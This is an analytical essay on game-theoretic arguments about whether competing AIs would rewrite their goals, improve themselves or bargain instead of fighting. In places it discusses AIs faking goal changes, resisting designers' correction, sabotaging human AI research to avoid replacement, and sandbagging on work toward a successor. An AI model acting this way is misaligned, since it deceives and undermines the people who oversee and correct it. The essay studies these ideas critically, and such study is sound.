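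An AI that maximizes expected utility is also vulnerable to absurd threats. In "Pascal's mugging", someone threatens a disaster so enormous that giving in seems worthwhile even if the threat is almost certainly empty. If a stranger threatens to destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips and the paperclip maximizer thinks there is one chance in 10¹² that the threat is real, the expected loss is a thousand paperclips, so it should give up anything worth less than that. Miller and colleagues suggest three public changes that would help. The AI could stop counting very unlikely future harms of the kind that muggers invoke, or it could change how much it minds giving in. It could also come to value revenge on anyone who tries this, which is the only one of the three changes that would make it more aggressive.

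An AI could also change its goals so that threats do less damage, without becoming any more willing to fight. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent that adds a meaningless goal to its utility function, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent may still give in, because it now wants to prevent the sphere, but if the blackmailer carries out the threat, nothing the agent originally cared about is harmed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview page, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

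Baumann also gives a reason to be wary of aggressive defences. If an agent commits itself never to pay, or comes to value punishing extortionists, blackmailers lose income and may punish the agent to discourage such changes. They would target its original goals, because those are what the agent cares about while it is deciding whether to change. A surrogate goal that leaves blackmail exactly as profitable as before gives them no such reason to punish the agent, but it offers limited protection because the agent still loses whatever it pays.

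In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build this behaviour into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to harm the interests of the person the model represents or to burn an equal amount of the threatener's own money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often. Instructing the model to do this worked much worse than two other methods. One was to train an older model, GPT-3.5, on suitable examples. The other was to have the model recognize a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and answer that threat in a fresh session that didn't mention surrogate goals. The translation method changed the model's other behaviour least. Developers chose the surrogate goal in these experiments, so the results are evidence about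 whether such a change is feasible, not whether an AI would choose it.

Miller and colleagues describe a stranger trick. A paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies that will want to hurt it, so it first visibly changes its utility function to make green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it. The modified AI suffers, but there are more paperclips, which is all the original AI wanted.

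### Getting others to believe the change

Rewriting its goals would help an AI influence rivals only if they could see the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could show others its code, or rewrite the code so that its goals are easier to read. AIs that wanted to keep the rest of their design secret could all let a program inspect their code and report only their utility functions. An AI's goals would also show in its actions, because it could disguise them only by sometimes acting against its own interests. An AI spread over light years would find this especially difficult, since it would have to keep copies of its code in many places and coordinate the disguise among them.

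A referee objected that if an AI can edit its goals at any moment, what a rival sees now may not predict what the AI will do next. Miller and colleagues reply in part that an AI changes its goals to influence others, so others should be able to predict some of the changes.

Each AI would also rather appear to change its goals than actually change them. If A could convince B that it had acquired a taste for revenge, it would get the same deterrence without having to wreck the data centre. B knows this, so it will look for evidence that A would find hard to fake. A might even change its goals for real, but first hide a program near its code that later restores the old ones. The new A would not want the old goals back, so it would use resources to search for any such program. That search makes the change less valuable to A, and the possibility that B is wrong to trust the change makes it less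 valuable to B.

Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about a paperclip maximizer whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. To reassure them, it gives half the weight in its utility function to their wishes, and later a third each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity. It considers faking the change, but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that such a deal would fail because, even if an AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell a binding commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI would do once it was much smarter. The article accepts that two superintelligent AIs able to read and check each other's minds could make such deals, a possibility that game theorists study as program equilibrium. Goal changes meant to influence others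 are therefore more plausible between rival AIs than between an AI and people.

An AI can also be worse off when rivals can read it easily. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle whenever it has one. An attacker who hears no announcement therefore knows the castle is weak and destroys it, which happens half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids. If a raid does 20 units of damage and destroying the castle does 100 (both figures are invented), the AI that cannot lie loses 50 on average and the one that can lie loses 20.

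A reader commenting on Häggström's blog post *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (2020) suggested that the AI could instead let a public random number generator decide whether it stays silent when the castle is strong. If it stays silent half the time when the castle is strong, an attacker who hears nothing can infer a one-in-three chance that the castle is strong. If that is enough doubt to make the attacker settle for a raid, the AI's average loss falls to 15. The AI therefore needs to be able to withhold some information, which it can do without lying.

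### Protecting the original goal

An AI that changes its goals once may change them again, and the second change may be disastrous by its original standards. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. So that they can trust each other, each gives half its utility function to the other's goal. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If war would leave the world with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while joining would mean no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks, their shared utility function scores war at 100 and joining at 150, so they join. After agreeing to both changes, the AI that originally wanted only paperclips wants to get rid of them.

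To prevent this, the paperclip maximizer could add a clause to its first change that forbids any later change unless it also produces more paperclips. It would then refuse the third AI's demand. But its ally, a thumbtack maximizer, would still have little reason to trust a partner that could drop its new goal of making thumbtacks at the next change. An AI could reassure its ally by accepting only changes that score better by every utility function it has had so far, although each added test would leave it less free to respond to new rivals.

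Such an alliance may also keep the two AIs' total concern for paperclips about the same, because when the first AI halves the weight it gives to paperclips, its partner starts giving weight to them. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences" and admit that it goes somewhat against the spirit of their conclusion. The referee who suggested the idea added that if AIs settle their conflicts by blending their goals, the values each AI starts with influence the result, so people represented only by a paperclip maximizer would not have their own values included.

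### When falling slightly behind is fatal

Miller and colleagues' most extreme prediction concerns the hyper-competitive environment, which they define by four features:

1. Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AI slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
3. Every AI has access to the same technology.
4. The AIs do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

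The third condition matters because an AI with better technology than its rivals could waste some resources on its own goals and still keep up with them. Miller and colleagues think this advantage would eventually disappear if there is a limit to what science can discover.

In one thought experiment, each AI meets another, chosen at random, every day, and the two play a game that is partly a prisoner's dilemma. They can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other utility functions that favour cooperation if the other's does too. Let p be the share of its utility function that an AI devotes to influencing others this way. The rest, 1 − p, goes to everything else it cares about, such as paperclips. If a higher p brings in more resources and many of the AIs are close to starving, competition pushes p towards one.

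In an invented version with ten AIs, each needs 100 units of resources a day. An AI earns 100 units if its p equals the average of the other nine. It earns one unit more for each percentage point its p is above that average, and one unit less for each point below.

- At first all ten have a p of 20 percent. Each earns 100 and survives.
- One AI raises its p to 30 percent and earns 110. The average that each of the others has to match is now about 21 percent, so they earn about 99 and begin to starve.
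- To survive, they raise their own p to 30 percent. All ten earn 100 again, but each now gives only 70 percent of its utility function to its original goals instead of 80.
- Another AI moves to 40 percent, and the process repeats until there is almost nothing left to give up.

Each step makes sense given an AI's original goals, because a paperclip maximizer that is destroyed makes no more paperclips. But if all ten had agreed to stay at 20 percent, they would have been just as well supplied.

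One of the three authors teaches the same logic to game theory students with a story about Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. A city near famine asks him for help. He destroys its remaining food and promises to free 70 percent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death. If some of the survivors had mutilated themselves only slightly, people among the doomed 30 percent would have outdone them.

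Because p measures how much an AI cares about influencing others by any means, extreme competition need not produce extreme aggression. In the daily game, the AIs that most visibly want to cooperate prosper. Miller and colleagues also compare two possible allies, Bill, whose utility function gives 50 percent of its weight to not betraying friends, and Cindy, whose gives 51 percent. Other things being equal, you would choose Cindy. They add that a blackmailer would choose the victim least willing to harm itself to get revenge, so competition could favor vengeful AIs too. An AI might become fiercely loyal to its allies and ruthless towards everyone else. It might also give up its scruples about harming outsiders, because they take up weight in its utility function that could go towards influencing its peers.

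Whether AIs would ever reach this state depends mainly on the fourth condition. They could agree on a maximum p, much as Voldemort's victims could agree to limit how badly they hurt themselves. Miller and colleagues call this a kind of repeated prisoner's dilemma and are unsure whether AIs could escape it. A change influences other AIs only if they can see it, which makes cheating easier to catch and an agreement more stable. An AI might still cheat by showing one neighbour a change that no one else could see.

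A referee also asked whether the argument defeats itself, since AIs driven by competition towards the same goals should find it easier to coordinate, which would ease the competition. Miller and colleagues answer that it depends on what the shared utility function contains. AIs that all value paperclips can work together to make them, but AIs that each value their own survival above all have incompatible goals, even though their utility functions have the same form.

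The paper relies on worked examples rather than a theorem or experiment. The examples make a good case that an AI can have reason to give up some of its goals, and that a smarter AI, which would understand game theory better, might choose different changes. The paper therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis as a claim about every environment, but keeps a weaker version, that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment. The examples don't show how often real AIs would have reason to change their goals. Häggström wrote in 2021 that superintelligent agents would change their final goals rarely or never, except in special game-theoretic situations. How unusual those situations are depends on how many capable rivals there turn out to be.

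The examples also cannot show which changes would win. Miller and colleagues stress that AIs might never converge on one utility function, because different goals could suit different places, or because the best goals for one AI might depend on its neighbours' goals. An aggressive AI, for example, might prosper among passive ones but waste its resources fighting others like itself.

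## The case that an AI would keep its goals and fear its own improvement

An AI can influence a rival by rewriting its own goals only if the rival notices. When nobody would notice or react, the AI has only its present goals to judge the change by, and Everitt and colleagues proved that a suitably designed agent in that position does not make itself worse at pursuing those goals. This proof is the strongest support for the view that AIs would leave their goals alone. Other writers go further and argue that an AI would be wary even of becoming more capable, because the improved version might no longer serve its goals.

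### Three kinds of agent

In Everitt and colleagues' two models, the agent at each step chooses an action and either its next policy or its next utility function, then receives an observation from its environment. Each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent, which discounts future steps by multiplying the value of a step k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total value is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. The agent can change itself in any way at any time, which is more freedom than a real system would have.

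How the agent uses this freedom depends on how it scores its options. It could score the future by its current goals or by the goals it will have then. It could also either predict its later actions correctly or assume that it will always act as it does now.

| Agent | Goals it scores the future by | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Either | Wants to |
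| Ignorant | Those it has now | Its present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Those it has now | The one it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

The chess player that overwrites its own goal is a hedonistic agent. Afterwards it might not mind being switched off, or it might care only about staying on. In the second case it could be very hard to stop, and it would have become dangerous without pressure from a rival.

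An ignorant agent predicts its future as if changing its code would not affect its behavior. Rewriting itself looks neither good nor bad to it, so it may damage its own circuits. Designers could easily produce such an agent by treating it as separate from the world it acts on.

A realistic agent scores an action a, taken after a history h, as

Q(h, a) = E[u + γ × V(π′)]

where E is the expected value, u is what the next step is worth by its present utility function, π′ is the policy that a puts in place, and V(π′) is the value, again by its present utility function, of leaving everything afterwards to π′. Suppose that π′ would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so π′ has a lower expected value than the policy it already has, and an agent that always takes the best action will not choose π′. The same reasoning applies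 at the next step and at every step after that. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, because that does not make its choices any worse. An earlier result by the researcher Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one of the best policies leaves itself alone. Everitt and colleagues showed that none of the best policies does the agent any harm by its original standards.

They also assume that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, which they describe as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are closed to the outside. But B would violate this assumption by reading A's code and backing down, so the theorem does not cover goal changes made to impress others. It covers A when A is alone or its rivals cannot see inside it.

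Even there, the theorem implies only that A would keep its goals, not that its neighbours would be safe. If A's utility function permits violence, A can build and use weapons while remaining a realistic agent. A would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its goals. If they had built it to learn its goals gradually from people, it would want to stop learning, because each lesson would change its current goals.

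### How small errors can grow

No real system always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent make small mistakes. It shows that one kind of mistake can destroy alignment, the fit between what an AI pursues and what its makers want it to pursue.

Their agent chooses actions whose expected value falls short of the best by at most a small amount, ε. Because it discounts the future, a loss of δ at step t weighs only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ when the agent makes its first choice. It can therefore accept a new policy that will do enormous damage, provided the damage comes late enough. The most it can lose from step t onwards is

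min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially until it reaches the second, which is all the value the agent could have achieved. With a γ of 0.99, an agent that starts within 0.1 percent of optimal could lose 10 percent of that value after about 460 steps and all of it after about 690. Heavier discounting speeds this up, so with a γ of 0.9 and the same starting error, the agent could lose everything after 66 steps.

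Limited knowledge is much less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too little patience. Such an agent loses some value at every step, but being able to rewrite itself does not increase its worst possible loss. For example, if its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent judges policies by standards that are almost right, so a worse policy still looks worse to it and it does not adopt one.

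These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to do so badly. Their analysis also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. Measured from the start with the agent's own discounting, the loss is at most ε. The later decay matters to people who care about the distant future, but it matters to the agent only if it was discounting as a shortcut to avoid calculations it couldn't manage.

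Competition could make the problem worse, because an AI that expects a rival to destroy it has a reason to discount the future. If A thinks that B has a one in ten chance of destroying it at each step, A should value the next step at nine tenths of this one, which is a γ of 0.9. A would then care little about what its code turned into after a hundred steps, and if it survived that long, it might have become something its earlier self would hate. Nothing in the mathematics makes this drift lead towards aggression, and it could as easily leave A passive or incompetent.

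Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason accurately about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself.

### Power in the jungle

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) derives a similar reluctance from a model of power. The model builds on the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which agents take things instead of trading them. A stronger agent can seize everything a weaker one owns without using up any resources, and the weak cannot band together.

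Gans fills the jungle with people whose strength s runs from 0 to 1, each owning f(s), and adds one AI that makes paperclips. If the AI is stronger than everybody and can always use more material, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything. This restates Bostrom's story in economic terms but takes the AI's strength for granted, so Gans then makes the AI pay for it. Reaching strength y uses up c(y) in resources and lets the AI take whatever people weaker than y own. The AI chooses the y that maximizes

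∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The integral adds up the belongings of everyone whose strength is below y. If the next person up always owns more than the AI must spend to overtake them, the AI keeps going until it is the strongest agent. In an example with invented numbers, everyone owns the same amount and their property totals 1. If c(y) is 0.4y², every increase in strength is worth what the AI spends on it, and the AI ends up with 0.6 after that spending. If c(y) is y², it stops at a strength of 0.5, because the people above that level own less than it would spend to overtake them. The AI also has to fund each step from what it has already taken, so its first step must be free. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine it starting by persuading people or trading services with them.

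Every agent in the jungle takes whatever it can, so the AI decides only how strong to become. The model therefore explains when an AI would make itself stronger, but it assumes that the AI is aggressive.

Gans then adds two assumptions about how an AI gains strength:

1. An AI can improve itself only by setting up other AIs with narrower goals. Gans defends this with the old economic argument that specialists do better than generalists.
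2. Becoming more powerful takes an AI that specializes in gaining power.

Under these assumptions, the paperclip maker could gain power only by switching on a second AI whose only goal is power. That AI would have a different goal from the paperclip maker, be stronger, and want more than the paperclip maker owns. It would use everything it seized to gain more power and would make no paperclips, so the paperclip maker would leave it switched off. The paperclip maker would switch on a research AI, which could find new ways to make paperclips but could not seize anything. The research AI would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason. The paperclip maker would therefore stay weak and trade for its materials.

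Gans doubts that the AI could design a servant that gathered power, handed over the proceeds and then stopped. The servant could never be certain that its job was finished, and once it switched itself off, it could not come back if its maker needed it again. It would therefore stay on, and might keep gathering power with resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This argument does not apply to an AI that can learn to seize resources within a single mind while staying committed to its original goal. Such an AI has no servant to fear, and in the model it goes back to gathering as much power as its resources allow. Gans leaves it to AI researchers and philosophers to determine whether such an AI is possible.

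Under the rules of the jungle in Gans's model, an AI with no strength would lose everything to stronger people, so it would make no paperclips whether or not it switched on the power-seeking AI. Refusing to switch it on makes sense only if people respect a weak AI's property, and nobody in the jungle does. The paperclip maker in the model also has no AI rival. If a rival had already switched on a power-seeking AI that was about to take everything the paperclip maker owned, the paperclip maker would have nothing left to protect by refusing to do the same.

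Salib, a law professor, reaches a conclusion close to Gans's but tries to argue for it without two of Gans's assumptions, which he considers highly debatable. The first, which combines the two numbered assumptions above, is that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialize in gaining power. The second is that an AI could not solve the alignment problem, meaning it could not make a more capable system share its goals.

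### An improved AI as a threat to the original

Salib starts from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people. That argument combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with the claim that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the right goal. The same reasoning applies when an AI is the maker. Suppose AI1 makes paperclips and is thinking of building a better version, AI2. If AI2 ends up with different goals, AI1 will face a stronger competitor for the same steel.

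Giving AI2 the same goal may not help AI1. If AI1 gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, an AI2 with the same goal will want credit only for its own, and will do best by pushing AI1 aside. AI1 could instead connect AI2 to the same scoring program, so that neither can gain without the other. But Salib argues that AI1 probably does not care about that score. Its makers rewarded it for paperclips, but it spent its training bending wire, so it may have come to value bending metal for its own sake. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Evolution shaped people similarly. It favoured those who left more descendants, but people value food and sex, not the number of their descendants. In a 2022 experiment that Salib describes, an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect every key it could find, and kept doing so when there were twice as many keys as chests.

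AI2 could learn to value something different again, such as casting paperclips in moulds. It would score better than AI1 but still be a disaster by AI1's standards, because it would use the metal for something AI1 does not value. AI1 cannot prevent this by copying its real goals into AI2, because training has spread them across billions of numerical settings that neither people nor AI1 knows how to read.

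Some improvements look safer but still carry risks. AI1 could make millions of exact copies of itself, but copies that each want to bend metal themselves would compete with one another, and large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. Salib considers running on faster hardware a fairly low risk, but a mind that ran thousands of times faster would face different problems and might develop different priorities. AI1 might also have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

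Salib is writing about improvements in general ability, but the same worry would apply to a change of temperament. If A retrained itself to retaliate more quickly against B, it could not be sure what else had changed, and it might end up retaliating against its own suppliers. A could buy missiles or learn where B's power lines ran without changing its own settings. An AI that took Salib's argument seriously would therefore prefer to arm itself without redesigning itself. That would do little to reassure B, but it counts against the claim that competition would make AIs redesign themselves to be more aggressive.

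### Which ability comes first

In Salib's account, whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk in an improved AI, making such an AI, and aligning it with its own goals. In three of the six possible orders, the AI sees the risk before it can align a successor, so it pauses until it has solved alignment. If it could improve itself before it saw the risk, it will already have made some improvements by then. In the other three orders, it can already align its successors when it sees the risk, so it never has a reason to pause.

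Salib thinks an AI would most likely learn to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved system, because each ability seems to include most of what the previous one requires. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly all it needs to recognize the risk. It must also know how to do original AI research. Building an aligned successor is harder still, because the AI must find one of the few good designs among many capable ones. Humans fit this pattern, since most people can follow the plot of a film about dangerous machines, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

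Salib adds that most of the more dangerous orders would be likely only in a world that was safer for other reasons. For instance, if alignment were easier than improving AI, human researchers would probably be close to solving it, since they already improve AI.

The argument treats alignment as something an AI has either solved or not solved. An agent that maximizes expected utility would instead ask how likely the successor was to share its goals, and compare that with the danger of standing still. Suppose that A has an even chance of beating B if neither improves. If only one of them improves, that side wins nine times in ten, and if both do, the chances are even again. A successor that has lost A's goals is worth nothing to A, even if it wins. Let q be the probability that the successor keeps them. With these invented numbers, A's prospects are:

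- 50 percent if neither improves
- 90q percent if only A improves
- 10 percent if only B improves
- 50q percent if both improve

If q is below 20 percent, A should stay as it is whatever B does. Salib has this case in mind. If q is above about 56 percent, A should improve whatever B does, although both would be better off if neither did. Between those values, A should do whatever it expects B to do. Without B, A could wait until q was close to 100 percent. Rivalry can therefore lead an AI to take a risk that it fully understands and would rather avoid.

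### Holding back together

Salib recognizes this danger and compares it to the race between human laboratories, which keep building more capable systems partly because they expect their competitors to. Salib replies that AIs might be better than people at agreeing to stop.

One reason is that the race may be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others has no reason to leave. The middle range of the example has the same structure. If q is 40 percent, A's prospects are 50 percent when both hold back and 36 percent when A improves alone, so A gains nothing by cheating. A should hold back as long as it thinks B is more than about 42 percent likely to do the same.

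AIs might also be able to build that trust in ways people can't. They could show each other their code, and programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate where people could not. An AI could also predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be very few AIs able to improve themselves. The first would have nobody to race against, and three or four could reach an agreement more easily than dozens of laboratories in different countries.

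Salib concedes in a footnote that an AI reading another's code would have to understand the relevant parts, and that this could be a hard problem. It is closely related to the problem that makes AI1 afraid of AI2. If A cannot find its own goals among billions of settings, it is unlikely to find B's. If it becomes able to read such settings, it can also check whether a successor shares its goals, which raises q and weakens the reason for holding back. The agreement does not have to be about goals, though. A might only need to know that B was not training a successor, and it could learn that by monitoring how much computing power and electricity B used, much as states count one another's missiles. Such checks would miss an improvement that needed little computing power.

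Even an agreement among AIs would fail if people kept building better ones. Salib suggests that the AIs might therefore sabotage human research too, by corrupting data, planting bugs, damaging hardware and producing false results. They would have another motive to do so, because their owners would probably stop running them once something better was available. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. But AIs that damaged other people's equipment because they feared improvement would be acting aggressively by any ordinary standard.

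### The predicted plateau and the record of 2026

Salib used this reasoning in 2024 to predict that progress would level off for a time once AIs became roughly as capable as people, "at least if the AIs have any say". Salib defined that level as being able to do every cognitive task as well as an average person. The leading models of 2026 are far better than the average person at programming, but it is less clear whether they match people at every cognitive task, so it is debatable whether the predicted plateau should have started by now.

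AI progress has not levelled off so far, and AI systems are contributing to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of the company's most advanced models, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published in November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the phrase to mean that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next systems. This may not contradict Google's report, since AI could do much useful work in a laboratory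 whose overall pace still depended on people and computing power.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of such work. Some observers see the beginning of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Others see people using better tools, as they did when spreadsheets replaced paper. If the second view is right, the evidence hardly weakens Salib's argument, which is about AIs that act on their own goals. A model that writes training code because an engineer asked for it has not decided that a successor would serve its interests.

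Salib explicitly makes an exception for narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that are unaware of their own goals. But the models of 2026 fit that exception poorly. Salib reports that GPT-4, now several generations old, could readily explain the danger that one AI might pose to another. The models that now write code for AI laboratories are far more capable, yet they help build their successors.

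AI systems that help with AI research may have no lasting goals that a successor could threaten, in which case Salib's argument does not yet apply to them, and neither does the argument that they would arm themselves against rivals. They may have such goals but no power to refuse, because their makers could retrain or replace them. Or they may want to be helpful and see nothing wrong with a more helpful successor. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that AI systems can be good enough to take part in AI research, and able to describe its dangers, without halting it. The prediction that AI progress would plateau has therefore done badly so far. But companies decide whether to build successors, and they face competition themselves, so the claim that an AI would choose to stop if the decision were its own remains largely untested.

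A better test would compare a model's performance on work that leads to its own replacement with its performance on equally difficult work that does not. An AI that wanted to delay its successor without attracting attention would do slightly worse on the first kind. Google found that AI has not greatly accelerated research. The simpler explanation is the limits of the tools and of the people who have to check their work, though deliberate underperformance would also be consistent with the finding.

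## The case that rivals would do better by bargaining

A could make a deal with B instead of fighting B or giving up the data centre. Omohundro's argument about basic drives suggests that almost any advanced AI would have reason to take resources from others. Carl Shulman thought this was much less true of an AI that might lose. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), he argued that the choice depends on whether the AI expects to get more by cooperating or by attacking, given that an attack could fail.

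Suppose winning is worth W to the AI, losing is worth L and cooperating is worth C. If its chance of winning is q, it should attack only if

q × W + (1 − q) × L > C

Suppose winning a conflict is worth 1 to the AI (W) and losing is worth 0 (L). If the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and cooperation gives it half the available resources, cooperating is worth about 0.5 (C), so it should attack only if it is more likely than not to win. If its goal needs few resources, the same half might be worth 0.95, and it would need a 95 percent chance of winning. Shulman therefore suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making believable promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force.

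Shulman was writing about AIs and people, but A can make the same comparison about B. The prospect of a stronger rival can also change the result. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that an AI that doesn't want to take over the world might still turn on its makers because it needs more independence to hold off more powerful AIs. If such an AI expects to lose nearly everything by waiting, C might be only 0.1, and it would attack if its chance of winning were better than one in ten.

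### What a war would waste

So far C has been a fixed number, but rivals can raise it by offering each other better terms. The standard account of when they should is the bargaining model of war, which Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, developed for disputes between states. Fearon asked why wars happen when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory the war would lead to.

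Let the prize be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning all of it in a war, and let c_A and c_B be what the war costs each side. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If x is A's share in a peaceful deal, both sides prefer the deal to war whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and a war would cost each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both sides would do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so the more a war would destroy, the wider the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. A stronger A should get a larger share, but its strength alone gives it no reason to fight.

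In the model, the two sides can divide the prize and neither likes gambling for its own sake. These assumptions might not hold for an AI. If A's only goal is a calculation that needs the whole data centre, 60 percent of the machines are useless to it, and it would rather take its chances in a war. But A and B could instead draw lots, giving A a 60 percent chance of getting everything. Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts this way.

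If A loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.5 to it, so it has a reason to ignore the result. Powell (2006) concluded that the two sides fail to reach a deal because they cannot commit to keeping it. Prizes that can't be divided are therefore not a separate cause of war, in his view.

### Hidden costs

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. One is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. The other is that one side might break the deal later.

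To see how secrets can lead to war, suppose that A makes one demand, which B must either accept or fight over. A still has a 60 percent chance of winning and would still lose 0.1 in a war. A doesn't know how much B would lose, but thinks 0.05 and 0.3 equally likely. These numbers are invented.

- If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case.
- If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is 0.3 and fights if its cost is 0.05. A gets 0.9 or 0.5, which averages 0.7.

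A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of war. B could announce that its cost is low, but it would say so even if its cost were high, because A would demand 0.25 less if it believed the announcement. Fearon proved that in such games, announcements alone generally change neither the demand nor the risk of war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that hidden information and a motive to misrepresent it are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example, A always demands 0.9, and whether war follows depends on B's cost, which A cannot see.

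Secrets about strength can do the same damage. If A puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent and B puts its own at 70 percent, A wants at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, so no split satisfies both. Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so A and B could try to share what they know. But A's best proof of its strength might be a flaw it has found in B's software, and B can repair the flaw once A reveals it.

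States can hide or exaggerate how much they mind a war, but an AI that can rewrite itself could come to mind it less. In the example, if B rewrites itself to lower its cost of war from 0.3 to 0.05 and shows A the change, A will lower its demand from 0.9 to 0.65. B gains 0.25 by becoming more willing to fight, and there is no war. Bargaining can therefore reward a more aggressive AI even while it makes fighting less likely.

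If one side comes to enjoy fighting too much, no deal will be better for both sides than war. In the earlier example, where war costs each side 0.1, B will give up at most 0.7. If A enjoys fighting so much that a war is worth 0.75 to it, B won't offer enough to prevent one. Fearon sets aside states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, do consider that AIs might not regard a conflict as costly even though people would. They call a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that everyone involved prefers. A taste for revenge that A adopted to get better terms could turn a costly conflict into one that A wants.

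### When one rival is about to overtake the other

Even if A and B know everything about each other, a deal can fail because their relative strength is about to change. Suppose each of two periods offers a prize worth 1, and whoever wins a war keeps every prize from then on. A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 percent chance in the second period, after B has improved itself. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

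Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A. If A keeps the peace, B can offer it at most the entire prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, B can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it won't accept less, and A can get at most 0.4. Peace is worth at most 1.4 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave A 0.8 and B 0.2 in each period. A would get 1.6 in total and B 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 B can expect from a war now. But B would have no reason to keep this deal once it was stronger. Although A understands B's motives perfectly and does not have to fear an attack, it still has a reason to fight. Fearon points out that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

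The size of the shift matters a great deal. The table shows what A can get from peace if B gives it the whole of the first prize. The higher total applies if A can get all the gains from avoiding a second-period war, and the lower total applies if B can.

| A's chance of winning in the second period | A's total if B gets the later gains | A's total if A gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
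| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 65% | 1.55 | 1.75 |

A attacks if it expects less than 1.5 from peace. If B improves itself only a little, so that A still has a 65 percent chance later, A will keep the peace even on B's terms. B then gets up to 0.45 in total, more than the 0.3 it could expect if A attacked at once. A rising AI may therefore do better by limiting its improvement or handing over some of its new strength. European states sometimes did something similar when they made gains and let their rivals take territory to compensate.

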